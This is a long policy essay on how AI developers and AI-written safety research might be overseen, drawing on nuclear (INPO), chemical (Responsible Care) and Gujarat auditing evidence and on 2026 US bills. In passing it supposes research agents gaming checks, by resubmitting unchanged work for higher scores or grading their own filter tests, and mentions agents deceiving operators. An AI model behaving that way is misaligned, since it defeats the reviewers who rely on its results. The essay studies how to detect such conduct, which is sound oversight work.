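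Ownership changed in the late 1990s, when several states opened their electricity markets and specialised companies bought plants from local utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation raised output by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. That would explain some of the improvement after these changes, but none of the improvement before them. Owners also permanently closed several poorly performing reactors in the 1990s, which raised the industry's average performance without improving the remaining plants.

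INPO seems to have helped, probably a good deal, as one of several causes. Output is also an imperfect sign of safety, because a plant that postpones an inspection to keep running will score very well on this measure until something breaks.

INPO's recent figures are worse, with emergency shutdowns rising in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO traced the equipment failures largely to feedwater, turbine generator and main transformer systems. It also concedes that its goal of halving serious equipment and operating events from their 2021 level is proving difficult to meet.

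### Davis-Besse and the confidential ratings

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had, over several years, eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. This was the same plant where a supervisor had averted an accident in 1977. The NRC had wanted plants of this type to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001, but the company persuaded it to let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that its employees had misled the regulator about the vessel's condition.

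Neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's evaluators had caught the damage in time. The failure reflects worse on INPO in one respect, because its purpose is to notice when a company starts to put production ahead of safety. INPO responded in 2003 with specialised visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems, and in 2004 with a statement of principles on safety culture. INPO's chapter in the NRC report attributes the visits to "several notable events" and doesn't name the plant.

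People who live near a reactor can't find out how INPO rates it. INPO argues that staff speak frankly to evaluators only because the company will use what they say privately and constructively. This is plausible, given that Peach Bottom's managers were defensive even in private. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether low ratings predict trouble or whether INPO grades leniently. The Peach Bottom ratings are public only because the letter reached the NRC, whose copy bears a stamp from a 1989 freedom-of-information request.

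INPO's confidentiality does not extend to violations of federal rules. If INPO learns that a company has committed one, it tells the company to report it, and makes sure that the NRC hears about it if the company doesn't.

Critics have worried more about the effect on the regulator. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". A regulator that trusts a private reviewer may inspect less, while the public can't see whether the reviewer deserves that trust.

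### New reactor companies

Both concerns came up again in 2026. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho found in April that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. INPO's programme had 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which is developing very small reactors, said it was too early to commit to a framework designed around large ones.

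Companies that have never run a reactor have less to gain from INPO than established utilities do. The utilities have watched its advice prevent costly shutdowns, while the newcomers mainly see dues and paperwork. INPO is counting on insurers to persuade some of them to join, and since 2023 it has had a separate strategy for new reactors. The NRC has been planning fewer inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is strong, but that culture is strongest in the companies that have belonged to INPO for decades.

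Frontier AI has a similar gap, since xAI is not a member of the Forum. A reactor company should find it harder to stay out of INPO once it needs insurance, but an AI developer has no similar need for insurance that would push it to join the Forum.

### Whether the model transfers to AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for learning from INPO. They draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and make five recommendations to consortia such as the Forum and two to national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI governance because the companies have the expertise and resources. They write about the safety of frontier AI systems, so their reasoning has to be extended to cover research written by those systems.

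The usual objection to applying INPO's model to AI is that AI developers compete, selling similar products to the same buyers. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by teaching its neighbour how to avoid a shutdown. RAND finds AI developers' voluntary security commitments inconsistent and exposed to competitive pressure.

Airlines show that companies can pool safety data while competing hard on the same routes. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, airlines, manufacturers and unions work with the federal regulator. In the late 1990s the team set out to cut the risk of death in American commercial flying by 80% in ten years, and it reported a reduction of 83%. (This work is separate from delegated aircraft certification, in which a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design for the regulator.) Some nuclear utilities now compete too,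 and INPO says they still share information.

Airline incident reports, though, seldom contain much that is valuable to a rival. AI safety research logs could, because they would reveal the methods used, and a method that makes a model more honest or more obedient may also make it a better product.

AI developers also lack a common insurer. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, finds that existing policies exclude most catastrophes and that the new AI policies cover small and medium accidents. An AI developer can therefore ignore its peers without losing its insurance. Trout proposes that government require catastrophe insurance, designed to encourage the leading developers to set up a mutual insurer like NEIL. The proposal would benefit the insurance industry, but it addresses the right weakness. If the mutual raised a developer's premium after a bad peer review, developers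 would have a reason to take reviews seriously, and the mutual's other owners would have a financial reason to insist that reviews be honest.

The lack of settled practice may be the hardest difference to overcome. American utilities had run commercial reactors for two decades before INPO sent out its first team, and a visiting maintenance chief knew what good maintenance looked like. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that AI changes too fast for pre-release audits to keep up, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Reviewing AI-written research is even newer, and a visiting peer from another developer may have been doing it for only a year.

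AI developers probably share a fate, but this is untested. Trout expects that a disaster at one developer would damage them all, as Three Mile Island did the utilities, and also that each developer will be tempted to cut corners while the others bear most of the consequences. It took an accident to convince the utilities that they shared a fate.

### What a visiting team could check

Suppose a team visits the developer of the safety filter that blocked all 3,000 dangerous requests. INPO's method is better suited to examining how the developer got that result than to determining whether the filter is safe.

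The team could begin with the decision to release a model and work backwards, asking who relied on the filter's result, who approved it, and what that person had looked at. The approval records might show, for example, that a reviewer accepted 300 AI-written results in an eight-hour day, an average of 96 seconds each.

Evaluators could then run the equivalent of INPO's simulator exercise by planting 20 flawed results in a batch of AI-written research and counting how many the developer's reviewers caught. One might be Bowkis and colleagues' test file with the telltale name. If the reviewers caught 14 of the 20, the best estimate of their success rate would be 70%, though with so few trials the true rate could lie between about 46% and 88%. The estimate would be imprecise, but no developer is known to publish one, and a second visit could show whether the rate had improved. The exercise would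 work only if the reviewers didn't know which batch contained the planted flaws.

The Peach Bottom case is a reason to look at what happens when no visitor is present. Agents work through the night, so the team should sample logs from all hours and compare results from closely watched periods with the rest. It should also talk privately to junior staff and contractors, who may know which checks people skip when a release is close. The team could ask them when somebody last rejected an AI-written result that a manager wanted, and what happened next.

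The agents' written reasoning would be worth reading during a confidential site visit. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four arrangements, with an advantage only in keeping models' reasoning readable. The rating assumes that no independent institution certifies anything, and the study says that accredited laboratories or auditors could improve it. A board like INPO's accrediting board could fill part of that gap by approving each developer's procedure for checking AI-written work and withdrawing approval if the procedure got worse.

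If a visit exposed a new kind of failure, the organisers could warn every member, as INPO does. For example, if the visitors found agents resubmitting unchanged work in the hope of a higher score, the organisers could issue a binding notice requiring all members to start counting resubmissions within weeks.

At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for an engineer, a visit that took 20 people two weeks would cost about $770,000. Visiting each of the Forum's six members every two years would cost about $2.3 million a year, which is three-quarters of the Forum's 2025 revenue but trivial for the companies.

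Finding suitable visitors would be harder. INPO forbids members from using what they learn for competitive advantage, but a researcher who has read a rival's logs can't forget them. As in Thomas's design, only permanent staff would need to see the logs, while borrowed peers could watch the reviewers at work and run the planted-error exercise. Peers on loan for 18 to 24 months, as at INPO, could see more, because much of what they learned would be out of date by the time they returned to their employers.

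In a consortium of only six AI developers, each company would soon review the companies that had reviewed it, and might go easy on them in the hope of the same treatment. INPO's 22 members and large permanent staff reduce this risk. Reviewers who trust the same AI judges as the company they review may also share its blind spots. Including a few people from universities or government laboratories would help with both problems, if the developers let them in.

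## The case for criteria set by government

The Forum, a FINRA-style body and an AI version of INPO would all let developers write at least some of the rules they must meet. Advocates of public rule-setting would have government write the rules, with advice from developers. Most of these advocates, like the SRO's supporters, focus on AI models, though one proposal also covers research done by AI systems.

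On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further. The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep even their own commitments.

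### Who bears the harm and who profits

The case for public criteria holds even if everyone is honest, although the letter relies heavily on distrust. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $200 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, twice the gain, so the public would want the release stopped. But if the developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be only $200 million, leaving it $800 million ahead on average. An honest company in that position would still set the permitted miss rate for its safety filter too high.

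Compulsory membership in an SRO would stop developers from undercutting one another, which is Thomas's main argument for it. It would do nothing about this second problem, because all the members share it. A dozen developers could all agree on a criterion that suited them but was too lenient for everyone else.

In their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry-funded AI evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that SROs can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

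### Who may choose the threshold

Any acceptance criterion includes a choice about how much risk strangers should bear. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No experiment can establish how many cures would justify a given chance of 50 deaths, and even the Forum wants public debate on how much risk is acceptable.

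In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark argue that letting industry write the technical standards creates a "democratic deficit", because private actors then make choices that belong to people who answer to the public. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) They also describe a "technical deficit", the difficulty legislatures and regulators have in quickly turning legal requirements into technical ones. They propose that government set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them.

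Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that 80% of American adults think government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. The figure measures support for regulation in general, so it doesn't show whether respondents would want officials or engineers to write the tests. The article that cites it argues for a self-regulatory organization.

Government can also compel disclosure, whereas a consortium has to ask for it. For example, a statute can require a developer to keep and hand over the log showing that nineteen filters failed before one passed, and can penalise the developer for lying about the log's contents. The House draft would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for knowingly giving a false impression of its catastrophic risks in a published safety report.

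### Input without authorship

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the fullest statement of the case for public criteria, concedes that developers have the deepest technical expertise, which is the obvious objection to having government set the criteria. It would therefore give them "real input" into the standards, but argues that "input is different from authorship". Under its proposal, a federal regulator would draw on developers' published commitments, technical analysis from CAISI, independent research and its own examiners' findings, and then use its own judgement. The regulator could raise the minimum standard when one developer proved that something stricter was feasible, but it could never let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle.

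ARI distinguishes between compliance and adequacy examinations. A compliance examination checks whether a developer did what its own safety framework promised, such as running 3,000 trials on the filter. An adequacy examination assesses whether the promise was good enough, including whether 3,000 trials were sufficient and whether a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable at all. Private auditors might eventually take over much of the compliance work, but ARI would never let government delegate the adequacy examinations. This division seems right, because a developer that can decide what counts as adequate can set a standard low enough to pass even an honest compliance check.

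The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would also keep developers' money away from the standards, but it doesn't simply give government the job of setting them. Only "neutral, non-industry money" should pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would run the evaluations. A small group with security clearances would use government intelligence to improve the tests "without the government writing the tests". Two of the proposal's three authors are former government specialists, one from the National Security Agency (NSA) and one from NIST, which gives their caution some weight.

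### Bills and laws in 2026

Several proposals that sound like government standards would leave much of the technical writing to someone else.

| Proposal or law | Who writes the technical standard | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Developers write their frameworks; auditors propose the tests and CAISI approves them; Commerce may set thresholds | Licensed external auditors whom the developer hires | Discussion draft, June |
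| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and third-party testers, plus independent auditors | Principles without bill text, October |
| Bill for NSA testing | An AI Risk Board based at NIST | The NSA | Proposed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers, in their own frameworks | External auditors, from 2028 | Signed in July |
| ARI blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited auditors | Advocacy proposal, August |

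The Great American AI Act comes closest to what Hadfield and Clark had in mind. An auditor seeking a licence would send CAISI a plan listing its benchmarks and methods. CAISI's director could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could form expert panels to advise on the decision. The director would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete, or if models the auditor had verified turned out not to be safe enough. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would need an audit every six months and would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems, which should include the logs of their research agents.

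But the developer would choose its auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The draft relies on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence. ARI would add stronger protections by passing all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer, and eventually having government assign a second auditor. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that followed in July, would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether auditors remain independent, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

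The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to the June draft's audits and data-sharing requirements. The draft's short duration may be a bigger weakness. Its framework rules, and Commerce's power to write rules under them, would expire after three years, while ARI's plan would last nine. Developers would have the first of those three years to publish a framework. A rule that took as long as FINRA's expungement reform would still be in draft when Commerce's authority expired.

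Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would have NIST write the standards. In February, she co-sponsored a bill under which CAISI would only promote voluntary standards, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). By October she wanted binding standards, with continuous testing and heightened review of systems that can improve themselves. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who would divide the testing by subject. Government experts would test whether systems can help with biological or nuclear weapons, and third parties might test whether agents deceive their operators. Most alignment research would fall to the third parties. The framework leaves penalties for later negotiation.

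The NSA testing bill would give the agency 21 days to test a model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, points out that release wouldn't depend on the agency finishing, and that the bill has no process for settling disagreements over the results. On September 29, the day Trump previewed the companies' self-policing pact, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia for an AI Safety Board.

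Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls the state's audit requirement for large AI models the first of its kind. The audits begin in 2028 under SB 315, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But ARI notes that the three state laws on safety frameworks so far don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. An auditor could find a developer fully compliant even if its framework allowed agents to write, run and grade their own filter tests.

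### Pay and speed

Kevin Frazier's claim that government is poorly suited to judging frontier risks is mostly about staffing. The House draft would let CAISI exceed normal civil-service pay scales, but only up to the vice president's salary, which is below $300,000. Thomas's benchmark for an AI engineer's pay is $1 million. *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Young, 2026) reproduces a statement in which even the Software & Information Industry Association complains that NIST lacks resources. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, about a twelfth of FINRA's budget.

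ARI answers that examiners could work under the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, and that government is more likely to run short of examiners' time than of competence. The UK's AI Security Institute provides some support for this, since it employs Bowkis and colleagues, whose analysis of how AI-written alignment research goes wrong is among the most careful available. A public body can evidently hire some people who understand the problem, but it is much less clear whether it can hire enough of them.

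A regulator, like an SRO, could update its tests often without a new rule. This would address Joseph Hoefer's objection, in the Washington Examiner, that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. The permitted miss rate, the duty to keep logs and the requirement that someone else write the trials could stay fixed for years. ARI takes this approach to reporting requirements, with broad categories in the statute and details left to the regulator.

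Brookings proposes a different remedy for delay. Developers would need a licence based on an independent audit, and the audit would count as approved if government did not object within a fixed time, as in American merger review. This rule protects companies from a slow agency, but it would be a dangerous default for AI-generated research, because a developer whose agents produced thousands of results could win approval by submitting more than the agency could read.

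### Political pressure and the unpublished framework

The government's conduct in 2026 is the best argument against letting it set the criteria. On June 2, the administration issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework in which developers would give the government access to frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Under the order, this process is voluntary and not a licensing requirement.

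Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, and the two sides negotiated privately for the next 18 days. ARI complained in its August blueprint that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

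The review framework was due by August 1. On August 4, officials went over a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Also on August 4, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) announced that five Democratic senators had demanded answers about the standards. The administration was still withholding the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

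A secret criterion is bad for research even if it is sensible. Agents can't design a filter test to meet a standard they haven't seen, and outside scientists can't point out that the standard is wrong. In a letter of September 9, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Government can therefore be captured even when it writes the rules itself. The signers accepted that some details might have to stay secret. A public body could reasonably publish its method and threshold but withhold the trial requests.

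Advocates of public rule-setting can reply that all this happened because Congress had passed no law. Under ARI's blueprint, only officials in senior posts named by the statute could issue an emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a good reply about wrongful refusals, but a wrongful pass is harder to correct, because a company that benefits from a lenient decision won't challenge it, and outsiders may never learn of it or may have no right to sue. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could also dismiss an agency head who had rejected a favoured developer's research.

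An SRO wouldn't escape this entirely, since the same president would control its supervising agency, but it would put one more set of people between the White House and the decision. Anthropic suffered most from the June order, yet its chief executive still wants a federal agency, which Kat Duffy said in a Lawfare podcast would be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

### Judging AI-generated research

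CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute spend most of their effort on models, but they could do some things for AI-generated research that a private body would find difficult. For example, they could base tests on secret knowledge. Scientists in the national laboratories know which steps in making a pathogen most people fail at, and could write the filter's test requests around those steps. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal for such tests has three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. A developer that learned only its score couldn't patch the filter to fit the requests, but it would also find a wrong score hard to contest.

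Government could also require developers to report regularly on how much of their AI research is automated. ARI's proposal goes further here than any of the SRO proposals. Developers would report every quarter, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the agents' outputs that a person examined. They would have four business days to report a major change. The filings would be confidential, but the developer would publish a summary of those on safety, evaluation and oversight.

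Each report would also have to show that human review was meaningful. Reviewers would need to be able to intervene before a result was used in further work, have enough information to verify it, and receive few enough results to assess them properly. A developer whose reviewer approved 300 results in a day would report 100% human review but would clearly fail the last condition.

ARI would penalise false filings but never a truthful disclosure alone. This partly answers the Forum's warning that companies withhold information when they fear punishment, but regulators could still use what they learned to tighten a developer's obligations. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would go further to protect candour, by barring every government from regulating an activity using information about it that a company gave CAISI for its evaluations. If a developer volunteered that its agents had resubmitted an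 unchanged filter twenty times, CAISI could learn from the admission but couldn't act on it.

A regulator could learn from these reports how closely people were watching the agents, but not whether any particular result was right. Checking that would take examiners who reran a sample of the work. ARI would have government permanently do a share of the examinations in every field, partly so that it could still reproduce the auditors' work. At $150 an hour, roughly what the House draft's pay ceiling allows, CAISI's entire $100 million would buy about 670,000 hours, or one hour for each result from about 400 experiments the size of the ten-failure one. Judging AI-written research is not among the 27 duties the draft gives CAISI, which range from detecting synthetic content to listing occupations that need more training.

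CAISI has no statute of its own. The Commerce Secretary created it in its present form and could presumably reorganise it again. It can test what developers choose to show it, but it can't demand their logs.

The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, and some of its supporters want to keep it that way. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would make the UK institute an independent technical body that advances the science of evaluation, promotes common international methods and supports outside assessors. The Forum's argument about candour applies here too, since developers now share unreleased models with the UK institute voluntarily. Under this plan, it could report that the filter's 3,000 trials amounted to closer to thirty, but another authority would have to stop the developer from relying on them, and Britain has not yet created one.

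## Does self-regulation work without outside sanctions?

Supporters of a voluntary body expect peer pressure and shared know-how to bring weak companies up to standard. Sceptics expect weak companies to join to improve their reputation and change little. Nobody has tested either prediction on AI developers, whether for their models or for AI-generated research. Economists have tested them on chemical plants and pollution auditors, and the results mostly favour the sceptics, with one large exception.

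### Responsible Care

The trade association now called the American Chemistry Council launched Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and industry polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

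The codes specified what members had to set up but let them decide how much to achieve. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association had a policy of revoking the membership of persistent offenders but had never done so.

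Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, so researchers could compare the emissions of members with those of companies that stayed out. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its narrowly defined industry. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its size and industry.

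Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts those with the most to hide because outsiders can't tell good participants from bad ones. A company with a poor record gained more from the Responsible Care name than a clean one, because the name helped it look like everyone else. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, since after an accident a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice.

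Firms also had motives for joining other than hiding. Large firms and firms with well-known names joined more often (King and Lenox measured name recognition by asking business students which firms they recognised). A company such as DuPont depended so much on the industry's reputation that it could gain from improving it even if others did nothing. The membership also didn't get worse over time, since the firms that joined or left after 1990 looked much like existing members.

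Members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler of two analyses, they improved more slowly. In the other, which compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and members could truthfully point to progress. But after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

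### Correcting for who joins

Comparing members with non-members can make the programme look more or less effective than it was. It would look less effective if the firms that joined had pollution that was unusually hard to reduce, and more effective if they had already planned to clean up.

To estimate the effect of membership in Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used only differences in membership that arose for reasons unrelated to the plant being studied. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company would find it cheaper to meet the Responsible Care codes and so be more likely to join. If it joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member's plant for a reason unrelated to that plant's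 own pollution.

A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so joining set a plant back between three and four years. Members may have tried less hard once the programme's name had relieved the pressure on them.

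The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. The estimate would also be off if companies applied lessons from one plant at another, for example if what Dow learned in New Jersey helped it in Louisiana. But neither version of the paper found that membership reduced pollution on average. The working paper attributed reductions to the programme at only a small subset of plants, and found increases at a much larger subset.

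### After outside certification

The association tightened the programme in stages. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how, in 1996, the association set a deadline for putting the codes into practice and began giving a board committee the names of lagging members. In 2000 its board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. The biggest change came in 2005, when the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

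*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

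One likely reason is that the auditors certified companies' procedures rather than their emissions. According to the 2013 draft of the emissions study, they checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals but did not set a level of emissions for it to reach. An auditor of AI-generated research could make the same mistake by certifying that a developer had a review procedure, with a form for each of its agents' results, without checking how many wrong results the procedure let through.

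Certification also arrived late. Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so the auditors were often checking for things the law already required.

Outside certification has a better record elsewhere. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. According to the same draft, the two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, even though nobody published the audits. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Andrew King also became more hopeful about Responsible Care, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. The later study of 821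 plants is a more direct test, because it isolates the change in the rules and measures emissions.

### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before the program had outside certification. They estimate that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants each year, or 69%. The reduction was 86% for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches related to the codes.

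These are large effects for a programme without penalties, and the two economists who found them also found that the programme raised pollution. But the estimates are imprecise. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the main effects are significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant. The sample contained 304 accidents serious enough to kill someone or put three people in hospital.

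Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The large estimate therefore depends on a calculation that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. That is possible, since riskier firms tended to join, but adverse selection would have to be very strong to produce such a large gap. A second method, which matches members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, finds a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even at that figure, the programme would have saved about $180 million a year in property damage.

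To explain why Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to what each kind of prevention costs a company and what the company gets back. Preventing an accident spares the company lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Much of accident prevention depends on management attention, and workers help because they are the ones who get hurt. The programme secured that attention by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution takes new equipment, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company that paid for the equipment might get nothing in return.

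Some AI-generated safety work resembles accident prevention. If an agent's coding error makes a safety filter block paying customers, the developer suffers directly and will want to know how its peers catch such errors. A consortium could do a lot of good there without any power to punish. Running 3,000 fresh trials in the week before a launch is more like pollution control, because it takes time and money and most of the benefit goes to people who will never know about it.

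### The Gujarat audit trial

If members can't be trusted to report on themselves, an auditor can check them, but the company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that shows how badly this arrangement can work.

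Gujarat had required the more polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost up to 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

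The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
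- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but when the engineers measured the same plants, only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false figure would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

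The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors replacing worse ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed. The average reduction is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped.

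### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the trial can't separate their effects. There were too few plants to test each one alone.

The accuracy pay is a partial exception, because it began a year later. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. Just as the accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group. The timing suggests that the pay mattered, but this part wasn't randomised, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have contributed.

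There is weaker evidence that the repeat visits had an effect of their own. Late in the trial, the engineers also visited some plants under the old system. Auditors with a reading recently checked at one of these plants became more accurate at other plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check their readings there too.

Only reasoning supports the other changes, though it is persuasive. If plants could still choose their auditors, a flat fee would not stop them from choosing lenient ones, and the deterrent effect of repeat visits would have to outweigh the value to auditors of a reputation for leniency. If auditors were assigned at random but the fee did not cover the cost of the work, they would still skip measurements. Higher pay without checks would still allow bribes. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the package should not expect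 the same result.

### Ratings, aircraft and oil wells

Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, have the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of its effects. In one, a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. In the other, an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

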